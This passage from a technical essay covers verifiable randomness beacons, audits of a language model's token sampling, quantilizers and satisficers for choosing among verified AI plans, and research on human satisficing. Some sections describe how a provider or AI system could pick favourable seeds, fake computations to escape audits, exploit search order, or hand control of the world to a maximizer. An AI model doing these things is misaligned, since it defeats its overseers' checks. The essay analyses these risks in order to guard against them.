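The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a randomness beacon that publishes a new value every minute. For audits, NIST suggests publishing a statement of what will be sampled and then hashing it together with a later beacon value to make the seed. Users have to trust NIST not to choose the values or learn them early.

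The drand beacon spreads this trust over a group of organizations, the League of Entropy. Its fastest public network, quicknet, publishes a value every three seconds. In each round, the members' computers jointly sign the round number, and a hash of the signature becomes the random value. This works much like a verifiable random function whose secret key is split among the members. Any group of members that meets a minimum size can produce the signature, and every such group produces the same one. A member who withholds a share therefore can't change the result, which solves the problem of the last person to reveal.

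If enough members collude to reach that minimum, they can compute future values in advance, and the published values will still pass every check. Yeoh and colleagues therefore propose a source whose values can be proved fresh. The latest block of a blockchain determines a set of random quantum circuits, and a provider has to run them on a quantum computer and post the results before a deadline. Some results are much more likely than others, and ordinary computers are believed to be too slow to work out which ones in time. If the posted results include enough of the likely ones, that is evidence that the provider ran the circuits, and so that the results contain new randomness. But this evidence takes a lot of computation to check, and the block that determines the circuits may be open to manipulation. For most choices among plans, it is probably easier to trust that fewer than the minimum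 number of drand members collude.

### Proving the order of events

A beacon is useful only if people can show that the commitment came before the value. In Karamuk and colleagues' protocol, the owner signs the commitment with the number of the current drand round and sends it to several independent servers. Each server records the arrival time, rejects late submissions, and uses the value from two rounds later. The owner has between two and five seconds to reach all the servers. Auditors require a receipt from each server on an agreed list, so one honest server is enough to prevent backdating. The researchers ran 630 local trials and deliberately delayed many submissions. All 807 submissions that the servers accepted used the correct round.

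An owner could still register several commitments and show only the one with the best draw. Karamuk and colleagues give an example with 1,000 items, ten of them flawed. A random sample of 100 items misses all the flawed ones 35% of the time, but an owner with five hidden attempts gets at least one such sample 88% of the time. Lim and Yong add that people can regain the same advantage by choosing which past beacon round to use, or by getting a new draw after a supposed failure.

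To prevent this, the auditors and the owner agree on a name for each draw in advance, and honest servers accept only one commitment per name. The owner learns the result as soon as the beacon value appears, and might abandon a bad draw and blame a server for the failure. The auditors therefore ask the servers directly what the owner registered and treat missing records as a failed audit, so a real network fault can also fail the audit. The rule does not stop an owner who can register under many identities, so someone has to control who takes part.

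### From a public value to a plan

The four-plan example from the section on quantilizers shows how to turn a public value into a weighted draw. With *q* = 0.2, the quantilizer picked the plans with probabilities of 25%, 18.75%, 56.25% and 0%. The designers therefore give the plans 4, 3, 9 and 0 of the 16 numbers from 0 to 15, respectively.

| Plan | Score | Weight | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 0–3 |
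| B | 8 | 3 | 4–6 |
| C | 8 | 9 | 7–15 |
| D | 5 | 0 | none |

They publish a fingerprint of this table and the sampling program, and name a future beacon round. When the beacon value appears, they join it to the fingerprint and hash the result. The last hexadecimal digit of the hash gives a number from 0 to 15. If the digit is b, for example, the number is 11 and the system runs plan C. Anyone with the table, the program and the beacon value can check this.

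If the weights added up to 10 instead of 16, a program might divide the number by 10 and use the remainder. But 10 to 15 would then count as 0 to 5, making each of those results twice as likely as 6, 7, 8 or 9. The program should instead discard numbers above 9 and move on to the next digit. Real programs use far more digits, which makes this bias tiny, but Karamuk and colleagues still remove it when they draw a fixed number of items. They also use only whole numbers, which avoids rounding differences between computers.

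Including the fingerprint in the hash also keeps draws separate. If the 100 power stations in the earlier example have the same table and hash only the beacon value, they all run the same plan. Adding each station's name before hashing gives each station its own draw.

Rejection sampling needs many random numbers, which a program can make by hashing the same seed with 1, then 2, and so on. But an operator who dislikes the first plan drawn may be able to make its proof search fail, so that the system moves on to the next plan. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the operator tried hard enough to find a proof. Designers can prevent this by verifying the whole list before the beacon value appears. If the list is too long for that, they can fix the search program and its maximum number of steps in advance, so that others can repeat a failed search.

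### Random certificates in ARIA's plan

ARIA's original programme planned to use a beacon for the safety certificates themselves. Most certificates in Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* are ordinary proofs. Because AI systems might not be able to find such proofs, the programme also explored certificates that record every step of a randomised algorithm, such as one that estimates a probability. Checking such a certificate means confirming that its random numbers match a verifiable beacon and that the recorded steps are valid.

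Suppose an AI system tries to show a plan is safe by simulating it 1,000 times, and the plan fails once in 200 runs on average. A fair set of 1,000 simulations has about a 0.7% chance of containing no failures. A system that can choose its own seeds needs about 150 attempts on average to find such a set, and each simulation in it would be valid. If the seed comes from a beacon, the system gets only one attempt.

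The proposal concerns evidence that a plan is safe, but the same beacon value can also be used to choose among safe plans if the designers derive a separate seed for each purpose. Ammann's 2026 plan for the programme describes several other kinds of certificates and leaves out the beacon.

### Checking what a language model sampled

When γ is a language model, writing a plan takes a separate random draw for each token. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) show in *DiFR* how to check these draws. The sampling program adds a random number to the model's score for each possible next token and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers follow the Gumbel distribution, so each token is picked with exactly the probability the model assigns it. Because the random numbers come from a seed, someone with the same model and seed can recompute them and check that each token had the highest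 total. The checker can process the finished text in one pass, which is typically three to five times faster than generating it.

In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched. The rest differed mainly because computers round and add numbers in slightly different ways, which can change the winner when two totals are close. The method therefore measures how far each claimed token's total falls short of the checker's top total and averages this over many tokens. A few hundred tokens were usually enough to detect a wrong seed or a heavily compressed copy of the model. Subtler changes typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

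Some other methods compare fingerprints of the model's internal calculations, but a provider can write any text, run the real model over it, and produce matching fingerprints. Others check how likely the tokens were on average under the model. Karvonen and colleagues defeated such a test by adjusting the temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is.

A shared seed reportedly leaves a provider almost no room to deviate, but that room can add up over a long plan. If 2% of the tokens in a 1,000-token plan are near-ties, the provider can choose either option at about 20 points, which gives roughly a million possible texts. This is a rough estimate, and many of the texts may barely differ, but an operator could search them for a preferred plan. Software that gives identical results on fixed hardware would close this gap, because the checker could then require an exact match.

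The seed also has to come from outside the provider. A provider that tries 1,000 seeds and reports the best one still passes the check, since it did sample the text with that seed. The designers should therefore fix the prompt, the model version and the sampling settings before the beacon value appears.

Checkers also need the model's weights, so outsiders can use this method only on open models. Lim and Yong's proofs can be checked without the weights, and checking one for a model with 70 billion parameters took 46 seconds. But their system always picks the most likely token, so it doesn't cover random sampling. It also proved only five of the 163 parts of the computation: the first, the last and three chosen at random. Even with a perfect source of randomness, a provider that faked one of the other 161 parts would escape detection about 98% of the time. It would take about 160 independent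 audits to have a 95% chance of catching a provider that always fakes the same part.

### A fair draw from a bad list

Verifiable randomness proves that the draw was fair, but not that the options in it were good. If the generator fills the list with harmful plans, the record of the draw will still show nothing wrong. Karamuk and colleagues note that election auditors face the same limit. A random sample of ballots can't show that no ballots are missing, so a separate compliance audit has to check that.

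For plans, the closest equivalent is the method from the last section that limits the solver to a random share of the verified safe set. A beacon can supply its random bits. The designers publish the specification and their encoding of plans as bits, then use a later beacon value to set the parity constraints, so the solver can't influence the constraints or prepare for them.

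## Accepting the first plan that is good enough

Random selection, quantilizers and best-of-*n* all depend on a random draw, but a satisficer doesn't need one. It goes through the candidate plans in some order and acts on the first one that passes verification and reaches the threshold. If 500 of the 5,000 verified plans in the running example reach the threshold, the satisficer could act on any of the 500, depending on the order.

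The idea comes from Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), which describes how people with limited time and knowledge make decisions. The word "satisfice" combines "satisfying" and "sufficing", as Wall (2021) explains in *Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing*. Simon's main example was chess. He estimated that eight moves by each player from a middle-game position allow about 10²⁴ sequences. In two positions he tried, a player looking only for a clearly good move had to examine fewer than 100 sequences.

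A player who finds a forced checkmate usually plays it without looking for others. Simon pointed out that predicting which mate the player will choose requires a theory of the order in which players consider moves.

He also noted that a minimum payoff is one more constraint. Designers can therefore write it into the specification, so that the verifier checks safety and adequacy together. Finding a plan that meets the threshold can be easier than finding the best one. *On Satisficing in Quantitative Games* (2021) found that, in two-player games where penalties add up over time and later ones count for less, deciding whether a player can keep the total within a threshold took less computation than finding the best achievable total.

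### Plans in random order

If the plans are independent draws from the base distribution γ, a satisficer is a quantilizer. Let γ cover only verified plans, and let *q* be the probability that a draw reaches the threshold. Drawing until a plan reaches the threshold works like drawing until one passes the verifier, so the satisficer picks a qualifying plan *a* with probability

γ(a) / q

This is exactly what a *q*-quantilizer does, even when scores tie. In the closed-form definition in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the cut-off M is then the next score below the threshold. The plans above M already make up the whole fraction *q*, so plans that score exactly M are never chosen.

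In the running example, *q* is 500/5,000 = 0.1, so the amplification factor is 10. If all five harmful plans qualify, the probability of harm is 5/500, or 1%. Going through a fixed list in random order gives the same result, so designers can publish the list, wait for a beacon value and use it to shuffle the plans.

The designers of a quantilizer set the fraction *q*, which determines the cut-off score, whereas the designers of a satisficer set the score and may not know the fraction. They can estimate it by counting how many verified plans the satisficer examines, which is 1/*q* on average.

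A satisficer does better than best-of-10 at the same amplification factor of 10. If scores follow a bell curve, the accepted plan averages about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.54 for the best of ten. Both rules examine ten plans on average, but the satisficer continues until it finds a plan that is good enough, while best-of-10 always examines exactly ten.

### Plans in a fixed order

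Without a random order, this limit doesn't hold. If a harmful plan comes first among the 500 that qualify, the satisficer always picks it, so the worst-case chance of picking a harmful plan is 100%.

A search order that looks sensible can be a bad one. A satisficer that examines the cheapest plans first takes the cheapest of the 500 that reach the threshold, so it maximizes cheapness within that set. A plan that skips a precaution is likely to be cheap. If cheapness follows a bell curve and the five harmful plans average two standard deviations cheaper than the rest, a harmful plan comes first more than half the time. Starting with the shortest plans has the same problem, because leaving out a precaution also makes a plan shorter.

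If 100 computers check plans at the same time and the system acts on the first proof to finish, it accidentally favors plans with quick proofs, and a plan with fewer steps may well have less to prove. The system should instead take the earliest qualifying plan in the order of the draws, even if the proof for a later one finishes first. This is practical because, as Rubinstein and Salant (2006) proved in *A model of choice from lists*, a satisficer that splits a list into parts, chooses from each part and then chooses among the winners in their original order gets the same result as from the whole list.

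Whoever controls the order of the options can also exploit it. Salant (2011), in *Procedural Analysis of Choice Rules with Applications to Bounded Rationality*, cites an internal study from 1981 in which American Airlines found that travel agents booked the first flight on their screen 53% of the time and made about 92% of their bookings from the first screen. American owned the reservation system, so it had a reason to list its own flights first. Smaller airlines alleged that it did, and the US government began to regulate the displays.

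Salant proves that every rule simpler than maximizing has this weakness, in that reordering some lists changes what the rule chooses. He measures a rule's complexity by the number of mental states a person needs while reading through a list. Maximizing takes nearly as many states as there are options, because the person has to remember the best option so far. A satisficer only has to know that nothing has qualified yet.

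A solver that searches for a plan meeting a specification is a satisficer, and outsiders may not understand the order in which it searches. The parity constraints described earlier help here too. If the specification includes the threshold, 500 plans qualify, and keeping a random one in 100 leaves five on average. Each harmful plan survives with probability 1%, so the solver returns a harmful plan at most 5% of the time, whatever its search order.

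### Setting the threshold

Designers can set an absolute threshold, such as a maximum cost of $10 million, so that the system has no reason to cut costs further once a plan meets it. *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits* (Feng, Ma and Zhu, 2025) judges learning programs by adding up how far their chosen options fall short of a threshold. An absolute threshold is easy to state and audit, but the fraction of plans that meet it, *q*, changes with circumstances. If fuel prices rise, a cost limit that half of all plans used to meet may admit only one in 1,000, which raises the amplification factor from 2 to 1,000 even though the limit is the same.

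Setting the threshold relative to a baseline avoids much of this. If γ imitates the engineers who now run the grid, designers can require a plan to cost 5% less than the engineers' plans do on average at current prices. A rise in fuel prices then affects both the plan's cost and the engineers' average.

Setting the threshold at a share of the best possible score, such as 90% of the maximum, is riskier. A commenter on Stuart Armstrong's *Defining a limited satisficer* (2015) lists this as one option. Suppose the best harmless plan saves $14 million and a plan that exploits an omission saves $20 million. The threshold is then $18 million, and only the exploit qualifies. The threshold depends on the highest score, which is the score most likely to be wrong.

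A threshold set as a percentage of the maximum also depends on where the scale starts. If the best plan earns $1 billion in revenue, 90% of the maximum is $900 million. If fixed costs are $880 million, that plan's profit is $120 million, and 90% of that is $108 million. A plan needs $988 million in revenue to make that profit, so a seemingly harmless switch from revenue to profit makes the threshold much stricter.

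The table shows what different thresholds do in the running example when plans come in random order, scores follow a bell curve and the harmful plans score highest.

| Threshold (standard deviations above the mean) | Plans that qualify | Average number of plans examined | Average score | Worst-case harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 0 | 2,500 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.2% |
| 1.28 | 500 | 10 | 1.75 | 1% |
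| 2.33 | 50 | 100 | 2.67 | 10% |
| 3.09 | 5 | 1,000 | 3.4 | 100% |
| Just below the top score | 1 | 5,000 | 3.7 | 100% |

With the threshold in the last row, the satisficer acts as a maximizer. *Contextual Exploration Using a Linear Approximation Method Based on Satisficing* (2021) recommends this kind of threshold, halfway between the best and second-best options, for programs that should find the best option. The program keeps exploring until it finds that option and then stays with it. This is the setting to avoid for plans that may carry hidden harm.

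Designers who can measure true quality on a sample can look for the score above which quality stops improving. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026) did this for a score that rates the safety of a language model's answers from −1 to 1. The share of answers that GPT-4 judged safe rose steeply up to a score of about 0, then leveled off at roughly 90%. The method therefore requires a score of at least 0 and doesn't push for more, because a higher target could make answers too cautious to be useful. Roughly 10% of answers above the threshold were still unsafe, so even a well-placed threshold doesn't correct errors in the score.

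Search also takes time and money, which gives designers another reason to accept a good-enough plan instead of looking for the best one. Economists have worked out the best threshold for a given cost of search, and a later section covers their results.

### When nothing qualifies

The threshold may be too high for any honest plan to reach. In *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018), the standard model of a satisficing learner keeps choosing at random as long as every option's average is below the threshold. A search among plans would likewise go on indefinitely if none of them reached the threshold.

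When no option meets the threshold, some learning programs turn to unfamiliar ones. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) describes a rule that multiplies each action's share of past trials by its average result minus the threshold, then picks the action with the highest value. Suppose a program has tried action A 90 times with an average of 0.5, and action B ten times with an average of 0.4. With a threshold of 0.3, A is worth 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and B is worth 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the program chooses A. With a threshold of 0.7, A is worth −0.18 and B is worth −0.03, so it chooses B, despite B's lower average. This helps the program explore, but if no action can reach the threshold, it keeps favoring the ones it has tried least.

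The worst threshold is one that only harmful plans can reach. If the five harmful plans reach it and the 4,995 harmless ones don't, a satisficer with no search limit examines about 1,000 verified plans and then certainly causes harm. Limiting the search to 50 plans cuts the probability of harm to about 4.9%.

A long run of rejections can also be a sign that the threshold is wrong. If designers believe that one verified plan in ten qualifies, 44 rejections in a row would happen less than 1% of the time. After that many, they should stop the search and find out why their estimate was off. Everitt and colleagues build this kind of stop into their general agent, which reports that the threshold is too high when it can't find enough separate sources of reward.

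If the search reaches its limit without finding a good enough plan, the choice of what to do next matters as much as the limit itself. Rubinstein and Salant's formal version of Simon's rule takes the last option on the list if none qualifies. That makes sense for someone who has to sell a house this month, but a power grid can usually keep its present schedule. Another possibility is to take the best plan seen so far, which turns the searches where no plan qualifies into best-of-*n*.

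### Thresholds that move

Simon expected people's aspirations to fall when good options are hard to find and rise when they are easy to find. A system that lowers its threshold after a failure can still have bounded amplification. If plans are independent draws from γ and the decision to stop depends only on the plans seen so far, the earlier argument about pools of draws still applies. The amplification factor is then at most N, however the threshold moves, where N is now the average number of verified plans that the system examines.

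Suppose the satisficer starts with a threshold that 10% of plans reach, and lowers it to the median if none of the first five plans reaches it. It then examines about 5.3 plans on average instead of ten, so the worst-case harm falls from 1% to about 0.53%. The average score also falls, from about 1.75 standard deviations to 1.2. The designers must not relax the safety specification as well, though that is tempting when plan after plan is rejected.

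People can also respond to failure by searching more widely, and Simon called those who rely more on this "persistent". For plans, widening the search is more dangerous than lowering the threshold, because it brings in plans from outside γ, for which the designers have no estimate of the rate of harm. Lowering the threshold leaves γ unchanged, so what they know about its rate of harm still applies.

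Raising the threshold after a success brings back the pressure to maximize. If each new plan has to beat the last one, the share of plans that qualify typically shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 each time, so after five successes only three or four of the original 500 still qualify. Wall calls rules that accept only improvements "hill-climbing" and contrasts them with Simon's rule in a simulation of managers who each solve part of a company's problem. When the managers satisficed, their aspirations rose and fell, sometimes dropping below zero, which meant they would accept a loss. When the parts of the problem depended more on each other, the managers searched so much that they could destabilize the company.

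### Choosing among acceptable plans

Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in 2015 that the usual definition of a satisficer barely constrains its behavior. The definition doesn't require the agent to make the least effort needed or leave the rest of the world alone, as people tend to imagine. A commenter on *Defining a limited satisficer* gives an extreme example, where the goal is to make ten paperclips. A plan that makes them and also kills everyone meets the threshold too, and the agent may carry out whichever plan its search finds first. It could even rewrite itself as a maximizer, a problem discussed in later sections.

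Armstrong therefore wanted to define the missing part explicitly. He suggested that a good satisficer for some goal should matter little to agents with other goals, who should gain almost nothing by trading with it or changing its goal. It should give little help to a maximizer of its own goal and little resistance to an agent working against that goal. Designers could also give it imaginary destructive powers that take no effort or resources to use, and see whether it would use them.

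In *Creating a satisficer* (2015), Armstrong turned this into a design with two maximizers. The designer builds the satisficer and is rewarded for success at the task *u* and for a low value of another quantity *v*, without knowing what *v* is. The inspector mainly tries to raise *v* and can veto the design. Raising *v* would reduce the designer's reward and lowering it would lead to a veto, so the designer's safest choice is a satisficer that leaves nearly every possible *v* unchanged.

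A commenter called jessicata doubted that this would protect people. Armstrong argued that killing or disabling people would make nearly any goal easier to pursue, so the change would show up in *v*. The commenter accepted this but raised another problem. Suppose that none of the possible quantities comes close to what humans value. The satisficer could then hold a lottery among them and hand control of the world to an agent that maximizes the winner, with the odds set so that the expected value of each quantity stays the same. The inspector would have no reason to veto this, although people would lose almost everything. The commenter proposed ensuring that human values have a substantial probability among the possible *v*.

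A more direct approach is to measure each plan's impact. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, look for a general definition of low impact that would keep a powerful AI system from changing the world extensively, even if its goal is dangerous. A commenter on *Defining a limited satisficer* proposed ordering plans by effort and side effects. A system that controls the light in a room would then consider using the curtains early, blocking the sun with a satellite much later, and destroying the sun so late that it would almost certainly never get there.

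This order protects people from side effects that the measure covers. But taking the plan with the lowest measured impact is again a form of maximizing, and that plan may do harm that the measure misses. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) therefore advises against letting safety criteria settle the choice completely. Its agents have to keep the expected totals of several quantities within an acceptable range. An agent might, for example, have to buy ten pieces of fruit for at most one euro each. Because the requirement concerns averages, an agent could also meet it by buying 20 pieces half the time and none otherwise. The paper therefore suggests preferring actions that make the outcome less variable.

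One of Dima and colleagues' safety criteria is "disordering potential", which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it malfunctioned or tried to. In a world without chance, this is the logarithm of the number of paths that events could take from there. Another criterion is closeness to a default policy, such as one learned from people. The agent draws an action at random, weighting each by exp(−β × penalty), where the penalty combines these criteria and β sets their influence. Dima and colleagues add that choosing at random among adequate actions is a useful safety measure, because a random action is unlikely to be special in a harmful way.

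A mild preference among the qualifying plans keeps most of the quantilizer's guarantee. If no qualifying plan gets more than *r* times the weight of another, no plan is more than *r* times as likely to be chosen as in an even draw. In the running example, five of the 500 qualifying plans are harmful, so an even draw has a 1% probability of harm. With *r* = 10, that probability rises to about 9% in the worst case, where the measure wrongly rates all five harmful plans the gentlest and they get ten times the weight of the others. If the five harmful plans correctly get a tenth of the weight of the others, it falls to about 0.1%.

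## Theories of satisficing and whether it is optimizing in disguise

Simon's idea of satisficing competed from the start with most economists' assumption that people maximize. Stopping a search early can itself maximize something if searching further takes time or money. On that view, a satisficer is an optimizer who takes the time and money into account. The dispute matters for choosing among verified plans because a threshold calculated this way will change if searching starts to take more or less time or money.

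### Decisions without a common measure

In 1934 and 1935 Simon studied how a school board and a public works department jointly ran Milwaukee's playgrounds. The two agencies agreed on the aims but kept arguing over how to divide the money between maintenance and play supervision. Under textbook economics, they should have divided it so that the last dollar spent on each brought the same return. Simon (1978) recalled in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, that they could not do this because nobody could measure what a dollar spent on either one achieved.

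Full maximization requires a person to know every option, work out the consequences of each and compare them all on one scale. Simon thought people usually can't do any of these. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* gives the example of someone comparing jobs by salary, climate and pleasantness, with no rate for trading one against another. Such a person can set a separate threshold for each quality and accept any job that meets them all. Designers who require a plan to cost less than $10 million and be completed by June likewise don't have to decide what a week of delay is worth in dollars.

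### The price of one more look

Suppose someone selling a house gets one offer at a time. Offers are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and each one costs c = 0.02 to obtain. If the seller has an offer of x, the next one is better with probability 1 − x, and when it is better, the average improvement is (1 − x)/2. One more offer therefore brings an expected gain of (1 − x)²/2. At x = 0.7 that is 0.045, so waiting pays. At x = 0.9 it is only 0.005, so waiting doesn't. Gain and cost balance at the value R for which

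(1 − R)²/2 = c

This gives R = 1 − √(2c) = 0.8, and the best rule is to accept the first offer above 0.8. On average, the seller gets five offers at a total cost of 0.1, accepts one worth 0.9, and nets 0.8. Under the best rule, the expected net result always equals R. For other distributions, R is the value at which c equals the average amount by which a new offer exceeds R, counting the excess as zero for offers below R.

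A satisficer with a threshold of 0.8 would behave in the same way. The economist George Stigler published an influential search theory of this kind in 1961, with buying a used car as his example. In his Nobel lecture, Simon complained that Stigler had poured the idea of search back into "the old bottle of classical utility maximization". But Simon had shown the same equivalence in 1956, for selling a house. He also allowed that thresholds that rise and fall with experience might, in the long run, settle at the optimal levels.

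### A score with two values

Another way to turn a satisficer into a maximizer, without assuming search costs, is to assign a utility of 1 to every plan that reaches the threshold and 0 to every other plan. A maximizer of this utility accepts any adequate plan and gains nothing by finding a better one.

*A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* uses two-valued payoffs, which rate each outcome as either satisfactory or unsatisfactory. A seller might regard any price of $15,000 or more as satisfactory. The obvious objection is that a rational seller prefers $25,000 to $16,000. Simon answers that the seller may have to accept or reject each offer before the next one arrives, and so may never have both at once. Also, if each extra dollar is worth less to the seller than the last, a two-valued payoff may approximate the seller's true preferences quite well.

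The equivalence between satisficing and maximizing a two-valued utility becomes awkward when outcomes are uncertain. The maximizer picks the plan most likely to reach the threshold, so it prefers a 99.99% chance of success to a 99% chance and may go to great lengths to get it. Simon's procedure stops at the first option it finds whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory. A satisficer that accepts any plan with a 99% chance of success would stop even sooner.

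A theorist can describe almost any behavior as maximization by assigning a utility of 1 to whatever the agent does. The description is true but doesn't show how hard the agent searches.

### What choices from lists reveal

An observer who sees only an agent's choices often can't tell satisficing from optimizing. Suppose plans A, B and C have scores of 8, 9 and 3, and a satisficer with a threshold of 7 always considers them in alphabetical order. It picks A whenever A is available, and picks B from the pair B and C. An optimizer that prefers A to B and B to C would make the same choices. The observer would wrongly conclude that the satisficer ranks A above B, although B scores higher.

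If a satisficer considers options in any fixed order and takes the last one when none qualifies, as in Rubinstein and Salant's version of the rule, its choices match a preference that ranks every qualifying option above all the others. That preference ranks qualifying options from earliest to latest, and the rest from latest to earliest.

If the order in which a person sees the options can change from one choice to the next, satisficing fits any set of choices. An economist can assume that every option is above the threshold and that the person saw the chosen one first (Columbia University lecture slides). Final choices therefore cannot refute satisficing unless the observer knows something about the order. A long record of sensible-looking choices by an AI system gives an auditor equally weak evidence about which rule produced them.

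### The threshold as a belief

The 2026 paper *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* gives a newer reduction, this time to a learner that combines prior beliefs with evidence. Its rule, described in the last section, multiplies each action's share of past trials, ρ, by the action's average result minus the threshold S. Adding S to every action's value does not change which is highest, and turns the value into a weighted average:

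(1 − ρ) × S + ρ × average result

A Bayesian who expected every action to yield the threshold S, and then saw some results, would form an estimate with the same mathematical form. But an ordinary Bayesian's prior has a fixed strength, whereas here the strength of the prior on an action equals the number of trials spent on other actions, so it grows while the agent neglects that action.

In one simulation, an agent with S = 0.6 alternated between two actions for 100 steps. One succeeded 20% of the time and the other 80%. The agent then chose freely and stuck with the better action, but its estimate for the worse one drifted back towards 0.6, even though the agent forgot no data. For an action that averages 0.2, the formula gives an estimate of 0.4 when 50 of 100 trials were of that action, and about 0.58 when 50 of 1,000 were.

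The drift does no harm while the better action stays above the threshold. But if that action had averaged 0.5 over its 950 trials, the formula would put it at about 0.505, and the agent would return to the action that had failed four times out of five. A Bayesian with a prior of fixed strength would have learned to avoid the failed action. The paper describes the rule as Bayesian-like rather than as true Bayesian inference, which seems right, since no consistent belief produces this behavior. This behavior is a reason for a system that acts in the world to keep a separate record of actions that went badly.

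### What the optimizer has to know

These reductions show that satisficing can be described as optimizing. Simon replied that people can't do the optimizer's calculation. Suppose a seller must accept any offer on the third day, offers are uniform as before and waiting is free. The seller expects 0.5 on the third day, so on the second day the seller should accept anything above 0.5. That makes the expected price from the second day on 0.625, which becomes the threshold for the first day. To work backwards like this, the seller needs what *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* calls "virtually complete information" about the offers on every later day. A seller without that information can start with a high price, watch the offers and adjust.

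Calculating when to stop searching also takes effort. Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, uses the example of shopping for toothpaste. Finding exactly when further search stops being worthwhile requires information about the brands not yet tried, and gathering it may take more effort than a better toothpaste is worth. Schmidtz accepts that a rough estimate of the stopping point is enough, but points out that settling for one is itself satisficing.

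Schmidtz also argues that satisficing and optimizing differ even when they stop at the same option, because they stop for different reasons. In his example, an acquaintance listed the features he wanted in a house and decided to buy the first one that had at least 85% of them. The first house he saw had 85%, and he bought it. He compared the house with his standard, whereas an optimizer would compare the expected gain from looking further with the time, effort and money it would take.

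The difference shows when circumstances change. In the earlier example, both sellers stop at 0.8. If the cost of each offer doubles to 0.04, the optimizer's threshold falls to about 0.72. If instead all offers rise by 0.1, it rises to 0.9. The satisficer's threshold stays at 0.8 until experience or a person changes it.

Satisficing has limits as a standard of rationality. If a seller who prefers more money has simultaneous offers of $200,000 and $210,000, Schmidtz sees no reason to take the lower one merely because it is satisfactory. The philosopher Michael Slote, by contrast, thought a person of modest wants could rationally choose the lesser option. Schmidtz thinks settling for less needs a justification from a wider perspective, such as the time it frees for other goals. The risk of hidden harm can also justify settling for less when choosing among verified plans.

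Simon's replies assume that the agent lacks information and computing power, and an advanced AI system may be much less limited in both. It could use a negligible share of its computing power to score thousands of plans, learn their distribution and find the optimal threshold. Such a system would not need to satisfice for Simon's reasons.

### How people stop searching

Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011), in *Search and Satisficing*, recorded people's searches in progress to find out which rule they use. Each option was an amount of money written out in words as a string of additions and subtractions. Lists had 10, 20 or 40 options, with either three or seven operations in each option. In the first experiment, 22 students made 657 choices with no time limit. They missed the best option almost 38% of the time and lost $3.12 per round on average. With 40 options of seven operations each, they missed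 it 65% of the time.

In the second experiment, 76 students could change their selection at any time during a two-minute round. The researchers paid them for whatever they had selected at a random moment, revealed only after the round. This gave the students a reason to keep the best option they had found so far selected, and it let the researchers see how their provisional choices changed.

Most students examined options one by one and switched almost only to better ones. Caplin and colleagues estimated a single threshold for the students on each type of list. A rule of stopping once an option reached the threshold matched about 86% of the decisions to stop or continue when the sums were simple and 78% when they were hard, compared with 50% for arbitrary stopping. A rule of searching for a fixed time fitted poorly, since students who found a good option early stopped early.

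The students had seen the distribution of values, so the experiment could also test whether their thresholds were optimal. The theory predicts that the threshold depends on the cost of examining an option and not on the length of the list. Thresholds fell when the sums were harder, as predicted, but they also rose with the length of the list. In the untimed experiment, the threshold for simple sums was $10.05 with ten options and $16.38 with 40. For both to be optimal, checking a sum would have to cost about 32 cents in the short list and six cents in the long one, although the sums were equally hard.

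Students were paid for the option they had selected at a random moment, so later search was less likely to count. This should also have made them less choosy as a round went on, but the data did not support that. Choices contradicted a model with a falling threshold in 32% of the relevant comparisons, and one with a constant threshold in 24%. Caplin and colleagues suggest that people use a threshold as a rule of thumb that works adequately in many settings. This is good evidence for Simon's theory, but it comes from students doing arithmetic for small amounts of money.

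Evidence from other settings is more mixed. In the lecture slides *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data*, Dean (2017) derives two predictions about browsing data. Satisficers should choose the last item they examined, unless they examined them all, and they should be less likely to continue after finding something good. In *Testing Models of Consumer Search Using Data on Web Browsing*, De los Santos, Hortaçsu and Wildenbeest found that online shoppers often went back to earlier finds, and that the prices they saw did not affect whether they kept searching. The shoppers behaved more as if they had decided in advance how many offers to look at, as in best-of-*n* selection. In *Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure*, Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) tracked people's eyes as they chose under time pressure and found a stopping rule with features of both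 optimal search and satisficing.

### Do maximizers do better?

Psychologists have treated Simon's distinction as a difference in personality. In *Maximizing Versus Satisficing*, Schwartz, Ward and colleagues (2002) gave questionnaires to 1,747 people in seven groups, including students, nurses, train passengers and potential jurors. The final scale measured maximizing with 13 statements on topics such as holding high standards and staying open to better jobs. People who scored higher tended to be less happy, optimistic and satisfied with their lives, and more prone to regret and depression.

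Iyengar, Wells and Schwartz (2006), in *Doing Better but Feeling Worse*, then asked whether maximizers at least get better results. They surveyed 548 students at 11 colleges as they began looking for jobs, and followed them for the rest of the academic year. Those in the upper half of the maximizing scale got jobs paying $44,515 on average, compared with $37,085 for the lower half. But the upper half were less satisfied with their jobs, rating them 7.02 out of 9 against 7.58, and felt worse throughout the search.

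The link between maximizing and pay remained after the researchers controlled for university rank, subject, grades and sex, but the salary analysis included only a little over a hundred students. Maximizers did not get significantly more interviews or offers, so the study doesn't show that collecting more options raised their pay. They relied more on outside sources such as rankings, advisers and comparisons with classmates, which accounted for part of the difference. This reliance may have steered them towards jobs that looked good by public measures. Choosing that way resembles choosing plans by a score that leaves something out, though here the score left out only their own enjoyment.

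Later researchers doubted that the questionnaire measures maximizing. For example, one statement on the student version is about having a hard time finding clothes one really loves. People who agree with it may be indecisive or hard to please, and either trait could make them unhappy even if they have no wish for the best. *On the meaning and measurement of maximization* defines maximizing by the goal of making the best choice, which a person can have without struggling over decisions. Research with an alternative scale suggested that maximizers may not be as unhappy as previously thought. Answers to the statements on the student version were also only modestly consistent with each other, with a reliability coefficient of 0.6, where 1 would mean perfect consistency.

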